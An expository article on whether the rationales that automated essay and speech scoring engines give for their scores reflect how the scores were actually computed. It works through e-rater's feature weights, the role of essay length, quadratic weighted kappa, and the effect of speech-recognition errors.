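# Whether the Reasons Given for Automated Test Scores Are the Reasons for the Scores

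## How automated scoring works and when a stated reason is faithful

Automated scoring uses computer programs to score essays, short written answers and recorded speech. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL test of English, has scored essays with its engine e-rater since 1999, and other companies sell their own engines. Many of these systems also give the learner a rationale, meaning anything offered as the reason for a score, whether highlighted errors, scores for separate skills, standard comments or a paragraph of free text.

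Suppose that a learner of English submits a practice essay to a website and gets an automated score of 3 out of 6. The page also underlines four verbs, labels each one "subject-verb agreement", and notes that the essay has no conclusion. Criterion, ETS's writing site, similarly combines a score from e-rater with comments on grammar, style and missing parts of the essay, as Attali and Burstein explain in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006). Most learners will take the underlined verbs to be a reason for the 3. If they are right, correcting those four verbs would have raised the score, or at least brought the essay closer to the next score up. But if the engine gave the 3 mainly because the essay was short, the learner can correct every verb, submit again and get another 3.

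### Constructs, rubrics and human scores

The construct of a test is the skill or knowledge that its makers want to measure, in this case the ability to write in English. Anything that affects the score without being part of the construct is construct-irrelevant. Handwriting clearly is, but length is harder to classify, and *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) gives the arguments on both sides. A writer needs a certain number of words to develop an argument, and in a foreign language the ability to produce them may be a sign of competence. Yet raters reward length even where their scoring criteria do not mention it, which looks like bias.

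Those criteria make up the rubric, which also describes the level of writing that earns each score. Raters may use a rubric to give one overall mark, called a holistic score, or a trait score for each criterion, such as grammar or organisation. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) uses a public collection of essays for each kind of score. The essays in ASAP 2.0 are by American students in grades 6 to 10, and each has a single holistic score from 1 to 6. Those in ELLIPSE are by learners of English, and each has six trait scores, for qualities such as cohesion, vocabulary and grammar. Trait scores may be less informative than they look, because a rater who likes an essay overall may mark up all its traits together, which psychologists call the halo effect.

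Most scoring engines learn from human scores. For the TOEFL essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues studied, two trained raters read each essay and scored it from 0 to 5. If their scores were one point apart, the essay got the mean; if they were further apart, it went to a third rater. Developers take hundreds or thousands of essays scored like this and adjust the engine to match the human scores as closely as possible. The training data include the raters' scores but not their reasons, so an engine that reaches the same scores in some other way does just as well in training.

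### Page's trins and proxes

This gap has existed since the field began. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in 1964 and described it in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), using two words the project had coined. A *trin* is a quality of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as apt word choice. A *prox* is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin or merely correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Page acknowledged that the program used proxes. The aim was to simulate the human judgment "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced".

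Clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards, and at least four teachers judged the quality of each essay. The program measured 30 proxes, including the number of commas, the number of prepositions and the essay's length in words. A regression then found the weights for the proxes that best predicted the teachers' judgments. The weighted sum correlated at 0.71 with those judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match. Page also compared the program with four human judges on 138 essays not used to set the weights, and concluded that the five were indistinguishable for practical purposes.

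Critics had objected that a machine might be able to grade mechanics but not originality. So Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, and used the same 30 proxes to predict each trait. The correlation for creativity was 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.69 for mechanics. That figure is impressive, but a trait label can hide what the program measured. A learner who got a low mark for "creativity" would look for fresher ideas, but the mark came from features such as word length and punctuation, and by Page's own account the program largely ignored word order. Page thought that writing suitable comments for the student would in some cases "tax any system which may be foreseen". Nearly three decades later, in an interview with Education Week (1995), Page still gave the trins as the goal and thought that the proxes "do a good job".

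### Four designs for a scoring engine

Page's program was a feature-based engine, as is e-rater. Such an engine computes a known list of quantities, called features, from the response and combines them using known weights. One example of a feature is errors per word. Anyone who has the list and the weights can calculate how much each feature contributed to a score, so the engine's rationales are comparatively easy to check.

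*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) reports that end-to-end scorers spread during the 2010s. In these scorers, a neural network computes a score from the words of the response, and nobody supplies a list of features. Developers usually take a network already trained on ordinary text, such as BERT, and train it further on scored essays. The network stores what it learns from the human scores in millions of unlabeled numerical parameters. Any rationale given with a score has to come from an additional technique.

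A prompted language model can score essays without any scored examples. The operator gives a general-purpose model the essay, a scale and some instructions, and the model writes a score, with a justification if the operator asks for one. Even when the prompt includes the whole rubric, the model may not score by it. Kucia and colleagues compared a prompt that gave only the trait names and the scale with one that gave the full rubric text. For the best model they tried, Llama 3.1 70B, the full text moved the holistic scores on ASAP 2.0 closer to human scores but moved the trait scores on ELLIPSE further from them. They tested only open-weight models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the pattern may not carry over.

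In a decomposed system, each trait has its own scorer, and any overall score combines the trait scores. Uto's experiment on ELLIPSE used a separately trained BERT model for each of the six traits. The models' judgements may still not be independent, because all six could rely on the same cue, much as Page's five trait predictions drew on the same 30 proxes.

Scoring can also be broken into parts smaller than traits. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, built a system for scoring short written answers that first lists up to 15 statements found in students' answers to a question. A language model then marks each statement as present, partly present or absent in a given answer. Each mark has a weight, and the sum of the weights determines the score. The learner can see the marks, check how they led to the score, and work out what the score would have been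 with one more statement present. It is still as hard as ever to know why the language model gave a particular mark.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

Scoring engines differ, and so do the rationales they provide. Some systems highlight errors or show trait scores, while others attach standard comments, which Attali and Burstein call canned feedback and rank below suggestions specific to the essay. For neural scorers, researchers have used charts of feature importance and heat maps that colour each word by its estimated influence on the score. Language models write free text, which can sound the most like a teacher.

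Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of an explanation that people easily run together. A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output, which for a score means that it names what actually moved the score. To see how the two come apart, imagine an engine that uses only the number of words, which raises the score, and the rate of verb errors, which lowers it. A short essay with many verb errors gets a low score, and the learner might receive any of these rationales:

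| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "Frequent verb errors lowered the score." | "The main claim needs more evidence." |
| **Not plausible** | "The essay has 180 words. Sixty more, on any subject, would have raised the score." | "The essay has too few semicolons." |

The remark about sixty more words sounds absurd but is correct. The remark about evidence is the worrying one, because this engine doesn't measure evidence. A teacher might well agree with the remark, and it may even be good advice, but a learner who spends a week finding evidence will gain only what the extra words bring.

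An explanation is not shown to be faithful by readers' approval or by better decisions from its users. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Their argument also applies to comparisons with human raters. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) uses textual similarity to measure how closely the two kinds of rationale align. Close alignment would show that the model writes what a rater would write, but not why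 the model gave the score.

A check on a rationale is useful only if the rationale could fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of explanations of any kind, and cites methods whose output stayed the same even after researchers had randomised the model's weights, so the methods cannot have been explaining the model. For scores, the obvious check is a counterfactual test, which means changing one property of the response, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the score changes. In the learner's case, the test is to correct the four verbs and score the essay again. Other properties are harder to isolate, since a learner who adds the missing conclusion also adds words.

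The result will often be a matter of degree. If a rationale blames verb errors and correcting them closes a third of the gap to the next score, the rationale named a real cause but left out larger ones. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and call for ways to establish when one is faithful enough to use. Kim and colleagues cite the explanations that language models write on request as a notable example of unfaithful explanations. Their judgment relies on studies of how models reason in other tasks, so it is a good reason to test a scorer's written rationales but doesn't establish whether those rationales are faithful.

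### Quadratic weighted kappa

Most published evaluations of scoring engines ask a different question, namely how closely the engine's scores match human ones. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which was also the most common one in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) brought together. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and it penalises large differences much more heavily than small ones. For a scale with *N* levels,

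$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here *O* is the observed number of responses to which the human gave score *i* and the engine score *j*. *E* is the number to expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of responses. An invented example has 80 essays on a scale from 1 to 3, with the expected numbers in brackets:

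| | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Engine: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 1** | 16 (5) | 4 (10) | 0 (5) | 20 |
| **Human: 2** | 4 (10) | 32 (20) | 4 (10) | 40 |
| **Human: 3** | 0 (5) | 4 (10) | 16 (5) | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

A match has weight 0, a miss by one level has weight 1/4, and a miss by two levels has weight 1. The engine missed 16 times, always by one level, so the upper sum is 16 × 1/4 = 4. Chance would produce 40 misses by one level and 10 by two, so the lower sum is 40 × 1/4 + 10 = 20. QWK is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. If the engine had instead matched the human on 72 essays and missed the other eight by two levels, four in each direction, the upper sum would be 8. QWK would drop to 0.60, even though exact agreement would rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

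*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) follows the convention that values above 0.70 are acceptable and values above 0.80 are strong. Human raters often fall short of these thresholds. Uto calculates that pairs of raters average 0.75 on an earlier ASAP collection and only 0.50 on ELLIPSE. The best engines in Uto's comparison average 0.82 on the ASAP collection and 0.69 on ELLIPSE, though in slightly different set-ups.

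An engine can agree with human scores more closely than two human raters agree with each other, although Attali and Burstein held in 2006 that this was impossible. Uto explains why it can happen. Each human score consists of a true score plus some error, so comparing two raters means comparing two noisy scores. An engine that predicts the mean of two raters has a less noisy target. If ρ is the share of the variation in that target that comes from true scores, a perfect engine's scores would correlate with the target at √ρ. Assuming the raters' errors are independent, Uto puts this ceiling at 0.93 for the ASAP essays and 0.82 for ELLIPSE.

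### Why agreement does not show how a score came about

QWK is calculated only from the paired scores. An engine that evaluated arguments and one that counted words would both get 0.80 if they produced the table above.

The word counter is a realistic example. Attali and Burstein pointed to a common finding that scoring by essay length alone can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a result in which the number of words and its square explained 53 per cent of the variance in human ratings. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) found that the 1999 version of the e-rater scoring engine explained little in human scores of TOEFL essays beyond what length already predicted. A 2001 version did better and depended less on length.

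An engine's agreement with human raters reveals its reasons only if scorers that give the same scores must also reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that several published tests of faithfulness rest on an assumption of this kind, and they leave open whether it is true. The assumption is unreliable here because an evaluation covers only a sample of essays. In most samples length and quality rise together, so a scorer that counts words and one that judges arguments will give similar scores. Their scores differ on long, empty essays and short, brilliant ones, but a typical sample contains few of either. Good agreement also does not guarantee that people can inspect the engine. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 contest in which the US National Center for Education Statistics invited systems for scoring open-ended mathematics answers. Several came close to human accuracy, but none met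 the contest's criteria for interpretability.

A correlation between length and score does not show that an engine rewards length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language models graded answers written by other language models. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every grader. Yet one family of writers produced answers of about 230 characters and the other about 520, and their average scores were nearly identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to the same question scored higher because they covered more of the rubric's criteria.

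The same caution applies to the correlations with word count that Kucia and colleagues report, which do not show what the model responded to. On ASAP 2.0, word count correlates at 0.71 with human scores and at only 0.47 with Llama 3.1 70B's scores. They take this as a sign that the model keeps more strictly to the content criteria. That may be so, but on ELLIPSE the model's correlation was the higher one, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for the humans. Altering the responses gives firmer evidence. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an experiment with padding, a simple form of gaming (raising a score without showing more of the construct). The researchers lengthened responses with meaningless text, and the language-model scorer did not reward it.

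## Comparing feature weights with feedback in essay scoring

For most scoring engines, finding out what affected a score requires a counterfactual test. When a feature-based engine's features and weights are published, researchers can instead compare the feedback with what each feature contributed to the score. Attali and Burstein documented one such engine, version 2 of e-rater, in unusual detail. The errors highlighted in Criterion's feedback did affect the score, but often by less than a learner would suppose. Essay length also affected the score, through several features whose names do not mention length.

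### How e-rater computes a score

The first version of e-rater drew on more than 60 features, and a statistical procedure chose a different subset for each prompt, as testers call the essay question. Version 2, as Attali and Burstein describe it, uses the same ten features for every prompt. ETS's *The Criterion® Online Writing Evaluation Service* lists five categories of feedback, and most of the features have a counterpart among them:

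| Features | What e-rater computes | Feedback category in Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults per word, on a logarithmic scale | A category for each |
| Organisation | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan | Organisation and development |
| Development | Average length of the essay's discourse units | Organisation and development |
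| Vocabulary | How rare the words are in general use | None |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word | None |
| Prompt-specific vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's essays use the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those of the best essays | None |

Discourse units are stretches of text with one function, such as a thesis, a main idea or a conclusion. Developers trained a program to find them, using essays that people had already divided into these units. The five-paragraph plan consists of an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion.

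To compute the prompt-specific features, e-rater turns each essay into a list of word weights, ignoring word order. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in the essay but rare in the training essays as a whole. The engine makes a similar list for the training essays at each score level and measures how closely the essay's list matches each one.

To combine the features, e-rater first standardises each one. It subtracts the average value and divides by the standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. It then takes a weighted average and converts the result to the reporting scale:

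$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_{k} w_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \frac{x_k - m_k}{s_k}$$

Here *x* is the value of a feature, *m* its mean, *s* its standard deviation and *w* its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the constants *a* and *b* give the machine scores the same mean and spread as a human rater's. A weight of 20 per cent means raising the feature by one standard deviation, with every other feature held fixed, adds 0.2 to the weighted average.

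### What Criterion shows the learner

*Automated Essay Evaluation* (Burstein, Chodorow and Leacock, 2004) describes Criterion as two applications, Critique, which finds errors and discourse units, and e-rater, which produces the score. E-rater's error features are calculated from Critique's counts, so a verb that Criterion highlights as an error has also been counted in the score.

Critique looks for five main types of error: agreement errors, badly formed verbs, wrong words, missing punctuation and typing errors. Its grammar check compares pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech with a large collection of edited text, and flags pairs that are much rarer than expected. It could therefore also flag an unusual but correct phrase. The feedback would then give the learner a true reason for the score but bad advice about English, because a false alarm lowers the score just as a real error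 does.

Criterion also flags passive sentences, overused words and missing discourse units. In an undated summary of research on the service, ETS says that learners see a score from 1 to 6, a comparison with other essays at that level, and a list of errors with advice on correcting them. The summary's description of this feedback doesn't include how much each error, or a missing conclusion, lowered the score, so one has to look at the feature weights to find out.

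### How much the highlighted errors count

Attali and Burstein estimated feature weights from more than 25,000 essays, with a separate model for each of ten groups: Criterion essays from each of grades 6 to 12, two kinds of essay from the GMAT business-school test, and TOEFL essays. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights. In the grade 7 model, organisation had 33 per cent of the weight, development 20 per cent and grammar 2 per cent. The four error features, including grammar, together had less than a third in that model, and none of them averaged as much as 10 per cent across the ten models.

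The weights also varied from grade to grade. Grammar made up 12 per cent of the weight in grade 6 but 2 per cent in grade 7, and style made up 11 per cent in grade 8 but 2 per cent in grade 12. Two students in different grades could therefore receive the same comment about passive sentences when style mattered much more to one student's score than to the other's.

The learner with four underlined verbs makes this concrete. Suppose that all four count as grammar errors and that correcting them leaves the number of words unchanged. The grammar feature then improves by ln 5, or 1.61, for reasons that the next few paragraphs explain. Some further numbers are needed, so assume a standard deviation of 0.75 for the grammar feature, 0.6 for the weighted average and 1.25 for the human scores. With the grade 7 weight, the corrections add

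$$\frac{1.61}{0.75} \times 0.02 \times \frac{1.25}{0.6} \approx 0.09$$

points on the six-point scale. With the grade 6 weight they add 0.54. The underlined verbs are a large part of the reason for a low score in one grade and almost no part of it in the other. Raising organisation by one standard deviation, perhaps by adding the missing conclusion, would bring about 0.69 points under the grade 7 weights. There the remark about the conclusion is the more faithful of the two.

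Learners may still find the error comments easier to act on. In *A review of ETS's Criterion online writing program for student compositions*, Long studied first-year students at a Japanese university and found the feedback helpful for some aspects of grammar, mechanics, usage and style, but weak on meaning and the organisation of ideas. ETS cites a 2008 study by Warschauer and Grimes of two automated feedback systems in schools, which found that without careful monitoring by a teacher, students tended to correct quick-fix errors to raise their scores and to neglect content and organisation. Concentrating on those errors is a poor way to raise a score under feature weights like those for grade 7.

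### How length enters the grammar feature

The obvious measure of grammatical accuracy is the number of errors divided by the number of words. Attali and Burstein did not use this simple rate, because most essays have low rates and a few have very high ones, which makes the distribution lopsided. A logarithm would even it out, but an essay without errors has a rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm. So they add 1 to the count before dividing. With *e* errors in *n* words, the feature is

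$$g = \ln\frac{e+1}{n}$$

and lower values are better. The values for four invented essays show what follows from the added 1:

| Grammar errors | Words | Value of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | −5.01 |
| 0 | 600 | −6.40 |
| 3 | 600 | −5.01 |
| 4 | 150 | −3.40 |

The grammar feature values of the two faultless essays differ by ln 4, about 1.39, only because the essays differ in length. That is a large gap, since the feature's standard deviation in Attali and Burstein's data was below 1. Criterion would highlight nothing in either essay. A 600-word essay with three errors gets the same value as a faultless 150-word essay.

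Under the formula, correcting identical errors also changes the feature by different amounts. If the writer of the fourth essay corrects the errors one at a time, the first correction improves the feature by ln(5/4), or 0.22, and the last by ln 2, or 0.69. All the corrections together add up to the 1.61 used earlier.

Attali and Burstein acknowledge that faultless essays of different lengths get different values. This has some merit, although their own reasons are purely statistical. A writer who makes errors at random, averaging one per 100 words, would produce a faultless 150-word essay about 22 per cent of the time, but a faultless 600-word essay only about once in 400 attempts. The long clean essay is therefore better evidence that the writer knows the grammar. This makes length partly relevant to the construct, but a learner whose score is lower for lack of evidence needs to be told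 that, and "no grammar errors" means something different. Usage, mechanics and style have the same problem because they use the same formula.

"Development" is a more misleading label. A teacher who calls an essay underdeveloped usually means that its ideas lack explanation or evidence. The feature measures the average length of the discourse units, so a sentence that repeats a point counts as much as an equally long one that supports it. *Automated Essay Scoring and the Deep Learning Black Box* (Kumar and Boulanger, 2020) cites demonstrations by the critic Les Perelman that meaningless text can mislead a scoring engine if it is long enough.

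The feature can even penalise a good addition. Suppose an essay fits the five-paragraph plan and has eight units of 40 words each. If the writer adds a fourth main point in 20 words, the average unit shrinks to about 38 words, which lowers development. Organisation stays the same, because main points beyond the third don't raise it.

### Weights chosen by writing experts

If statistics produce weights that teachers would not recognise, experts could set the weights themselves. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, tried this with essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American students' knowledge and skills. They used two essays from each of 1,255 eighth-graders, building the scoring models with the essays of 250 students and checking them with those of the other 1,005.

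Their version of e-rater was the one ETS used operationally at the time. It had 12 features in five groups, and one feature was the number of words. Regression set the other 11 weights, while length had a fixed weight of 30 per cent, a common default for e-rater then. ETS had often fixed this weight by hand to keep length from having too much influence, which implies that regression alone would have given length more weight. The NAEP rubrics did not explicitly mention length.

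Ten teachers, state education officials and academics formed two committees of five. They first weighted the five groups in the abstract, then learned how e-rater measured each one and revised their weights. Committee 1 also saw the statistical weights before making its final choice, and committee 2 did not. For the first essay, the average weights in per cent were:

| | Statistical | Committee 1, first | Committee 1, final | Committee 2, first | Committee 2, final |
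|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar, usage, mechanics, style** | 43 | 13 | 25 | 16 | 23 |
| **Organisation and development** | 14 | 37 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| **Prompt-specific vocabulary** | 6 | 28 | 19 | 35 | 40 |
| **Word complexity** | 8 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| **Essay length** | 30 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 2 |

The results for the second essay were similar. At first the committees' weights differed from each other by only 3 or 4 points on average, and from the statistical weights by 17 to 21. These averages hide some disagreement among members, whose weights for organisation and development ranged from 0 to 50 in committee 2.

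Both committees gave less weight to organisation and development after learning what the features measured. Members objected that e-rater recognised only the five-paragraph plan, and some gave extra weight to features they found less inappropriate to limit the influence of those they disliked most. The final weights are therefore a compromise between what the experts valued and how well they thought e-rater could measure it. Committee 1 also moved towards the statistical weights it had seen, but the effect of seeing them is uncertain because there were only two groups of five people.

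The expert weights had a cost in agreement with human scores. In this table, pairs of numbers are for the first and second essay:

| | Human rater | Statistical weights | Committee 1 | Committee 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with a human rater's scores** | – | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.66, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.68 |
| **Loss of exact agreement, in percentage points** | – | – | 3 to 7 | 6 to 14 |
| **Correlation with performance on other NAEP essays** | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.52 |
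| **Correlation with number of words** | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.73, 0.76 |

Committee 1's weights ranked the essays about as well as the statistical ones did. Committee 2's did worse, but the gap was smaller when the standard was the same students' scores on other prompts, given by different raters. Human scores are also a questionable standard for weights. Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest that raters under pressure to work fast and agree with one another may concentrate on errors, which are quick to spot. If so, regression would build that focus on errors into the weights, even though it isn't in the rubric.

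Another of their results counts against the expert weights. For each prompt, they picked the 60 responses on which a committee's version of e-rater disagreed most with the human rater, and asked the committee's members which score was better without telling them which was e-rater's. In three of the four comparisons, the experts' final scores were much closer to the human rater's than to e-rater's, and the experts' main reasons were content and organisation. If e-rater's "organisation" feature measures something narrower than what experts mean by the word, giving it the weight they want does not make e-rater score organisation as they do.

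### What a weight means when features are correlated

The last row of the table shows that scores correlated more strongly with essay length after Committee 1 cut the weight of length from 30 to 19 per cent. Ben-Simon and Bennett explain that the committee had also raised the weight of organisation and development. In this version of e-rater, those features were the number of discourse units and their average length in words. Multiplying the two gives the length of the essay, so raising their weight also increased the influence of length on the scores.

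In general, the correlation between the score and a feature *j* depends on all the weights and on how the features correlate with one another:

$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{score}, z_j) = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_k w_i w_k r_{ik}}}$$

An essay-scoring engine might give length a weight of 30 per cent, development 20 per cent and grammar 50 per cent. If length and development correlate at 0.8 and grammar is unrelated to both, the score correlates with length at 0.67. If experts then change the weights to 10, 50 and 40 per cent, that correlation rises to 0.71, even though length has lost two-thirds of its weight.

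*Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005), an earlier report on the same study, defines the development feature as the average length of a unit divided by the total length of the essay. If the units cover the whole essay, this equals 1 divided by the number of units and contains no information about length. Both later papers use the average length itself, which fits the results better. Someone checking the engine against the 2005 definition would have missed one of the main ways length entered the score.

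Correlation also helps explain why the published weights seem to conflict. In Attali and Burstein's model for grade 8, organisation and development together had at least 30 per cent of the weight. In the NAEP study, also with eighth-graders, regression gave them 14 per cent for one essay and 9 per cent for the other. But the word count had 30 per cent in that study, so features that largely duplicate length added little. Attali and Burstein's ten features do not include a word count, so organisation and development carry weight that would otherwise go to it. The essays differed too, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Still, nobody can say what share of a score depends on organisation without knowing which other features the engine uses.

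A feature's weight shows exactly how the score responds when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. But writers can seldom change one feature alone. Adding a supporting idea with an example lengthens the essay, adds a discourse unit, spreads the existing errors over more words and probably changes the vocabulary. The sound way to check a piece of feedback is therefore to revise the essay as it suggests, compute all the features for both drafts, and add up the weighted changes.

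Criterion has produced plenty of data for such a check. ETS summarises a 2004 study in which Attali compared the first and last drafts of more than 9,000 resubmitted essays. Scores rose by almost half a standard deviation. Error rates fell by about a quarter, development rose by 0.31 standard deviations, and the later drafts had more main points, supporting ideas and conclusions. These changes happened together, so the drop in errors may not account for the whole gain. E-rater's score is a sum of its features' contributions, so its developers could calculate exactly how much each one added. The higher scores don't establish that the later drafts were better essays, because only e-rater scored them.

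### The case for a small set of meaningful features

These flaws are visible because the design is open to inspection, and Attali and Burstein chose it partly for that reason. Rival engines used hundreds of features, many of them undisclosed. When features are numerous and correlated, regression may give one of them a large weight for one prompt and none for the next, or reverse its sign, so that the same trait earns points in one essay and loses them in another. Such a model is also hard to explain to the people it scores. With ten features, a test's owners can look at every weight, rule out negative ones and decide what should count. Attali and Burstein also prefer features that can serve as useful advice. In effect, they try to make rationales faithful from the start by building the score from features the engine can comment on.

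They found that scores from a single set of weights, averaged over all ten models, agreed with human scores about as well as scores from weights fitted to each prompt. They also compared the scores of almost 2,000 students who had each written two essays. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average scores of two human raters correlated at 0.58. After correcting for the unreliability of both kinds of score, they estimated the correlation between e-rater and human scores at 0.97 and concluded that the two measure virtually the same construct.

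That conclusion is too strong, since a word counter can also agree closely with human raters, and students who write long essays on one prompt probably do so on the next. Attali and Burstein themselves cite an older study in which a multiple-choice test of English, which involved no writing, correlated with essay writing at 0.90 after the same correction. Interchangeable weights also don't show why raters gave the scores they did. They give developers some freedom to choose weights on educational grounds, although committee 2's results suggest that this freedom has limits. The choice of weights can also affect groups of test takers differently, since Attali found that TOEFL candidates from Asia did better on organisation and worse on the error features than others.

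### Checking an engine today

Repeating this comparison on a current e-rater score requires the current features, weights and scaling. The figures from 2006 and 2007 are not a substitute because the weights changed so much between grades and between versions. On its website, ETS says the engine identifies "features related to writing proficiency" and uses a model built on the theory of writing, but this description is too general to use for the comparison.

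Turnitin, whose software many universities use to collect and check assignments, used to offer e-rater's grammar feedback as an option. ETS stopped supporting the service, according to Turnitin's *The ETS (computer editing) on student drafts*, and Chapman University's *Update on the sunset of the ETS e-rater tool in Turnitin* (2025) gives the end date as 31 December 2024. Instructors had used the comments while grading the work themselves, so e-rater's weights cannot show whether the comments were the reasons for the grades.

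Many newer scorers have named features but no simple list of weights. Kumar and Boulanger trained neural networks on features of 1,567 essays by grade 7 students to predict scores for ideas, organisation, style and conventions. On average, the QWK was 0.72 between the predictions and the combined human scores, and 0.60 between the two raters. A single percentage per feature can't describe how the networks combine features, so Kumar and Boulanger had to estimate each feature's importance afterwards. These estimates need even more care than e-rater's weights, because correlated features can share or swap importance in a network too.

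The essays they used suit this kind of check because the test had an explicit formula for the overall score. It added the scores for ideas, organisation and style to twice the score for conventions, meaning grammar, spelling and punctuation, so conventions made up 40 per cent of the available points. An engine that placed about 40 per cent of its weight on errors would match that test's stated priorities. For the NAEP essays, regression produced almost the same figure, but both committees of experts thought it far too high.

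## Comparing scoring features with feedback in speech scoring

An essay engine works from the words the learner typed, but most of a speech engine's features depend on a transcript that another program, the speech recogniser, produces from a recording. Recognisers make mistakes, so a learner can lose points over words they never said. If the feedback then attributes the lost points to vocabulary, comparing feature weights with the feedback will not expose the problem, because the vocabulary feature, though computed from a faulty transcript, did lower the score.

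### From the recording to the score

*Automated Speech Scoring System Under The Lens* (Bamdev, Grover and colleagues, 2021) describes each stage of a speech-scoring engine. The engine scored a spoken English test that the American company Second Language Testing uses to screen job applicants, most of them from the Philippines. Candidates answered six prompts, and two experts rated each answer on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2.

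After the recogniser had transcribed an answer, a program called a forced aligner matched the transcript to the audio to find when each word and sound began and ended. The engine then computed five groups of features, and a machine-learning model turned them into a score:

| Features | Examples | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Words per second, silences per word, "um" and "uh" per second | Transcript and timings |
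| Pronunciation and prosody (stress and rhythm) | Time between stressed syllables, variation in the length of consonants | Timings and stored stress patterns |
| Grammar and vocabulary | Number of different words, clauses per sentence | Transcript with added punctuation |
| Content | How often each word occurs, weighted by its rarity | Transcript |
| Acoustic | Pitch, loudness, total duration | Audio |

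Factors that the feedback doesn't mention can affect a score at several points. For example, speech has no punctuation, so a separate program had to add it before the engine could count clauses per sentence. If that program puts a full stop in the wrong place, the grammar features change, even though the speaker didn't cause the error.

The stress features have a similar weakness. The aligner relied on fixed stress patterns, so the percentage of stressed syllables depended largely on which words the speaker chose. That percentage correlated with human scores at only 0.04, compared with 0.38 in ETS's data. Bamdev and colleagues attributed the difference to ETS's aligner, which also used acoustic information. Their own engine hardly measured how candidates stressed their words, so "Work on your word stress" would have been poor feedback from it.

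In a conversation, the engine must also identify who is speaking. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, scored role-plays between learners and interviewers and found that software could not reliably tell the voices apart. Uehara therefore relied mainly on official transcripts of the learners' turns. Without them, the engine might have credited a learner for the interviewer's fluent questions.

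### Recognition errors as a hidden cause

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Bamdev and colleagues' engine had a word error rate of 20.2 per cent. Answers to their fourth prompt averaged 181 words, so a typical answer would contain about 36 errors. Another engine for the same test, described in *Speaker-Conditioned Hierarchical Modeling for Automated Speech Scoring* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), had a rate of 16.6 per cent. Recognisers have improved since, but even one error can affect several features.

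Suppose a learner says, "The reservoir supplies the whole province," and the recogniser writes, "The reserve war supplies the whole province." The vocabulary and content features no longer count "reservoir", which is both rare and on topic. A grammar feature based on how likely the word sequence is will probably fall. Words per second rises slightly because the transcript has an extra word. The learner may then get feedback that the answer needs more precise vocabulary, even though they said "reservoir".

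Speech recognition errors can also help the learner. Bamdev and colleagues' recogniser used a language model that gave higher probability to common word sequences, so it could have transcribed "he go to work" as "he goes to work" and hidden the grammar error.

Whether a recognition error is construct-irrelevant depends on its cause. If the learner pronounced "reservoir" so badly that a human listener would also have misheard it, a lower score may be fair, but the feedback should identify pronunciation as the problem. If the cause was a cheap microphone, a noisy room or an accent that was rare in the recogniser's training data, the learner has done nothing wrong. Uehara's scorer uses the recogniser's confidence in each word as a feature, as a proxy for intelligibility. This is reasonable for clean recordings, but background noise could also lower the confidence.

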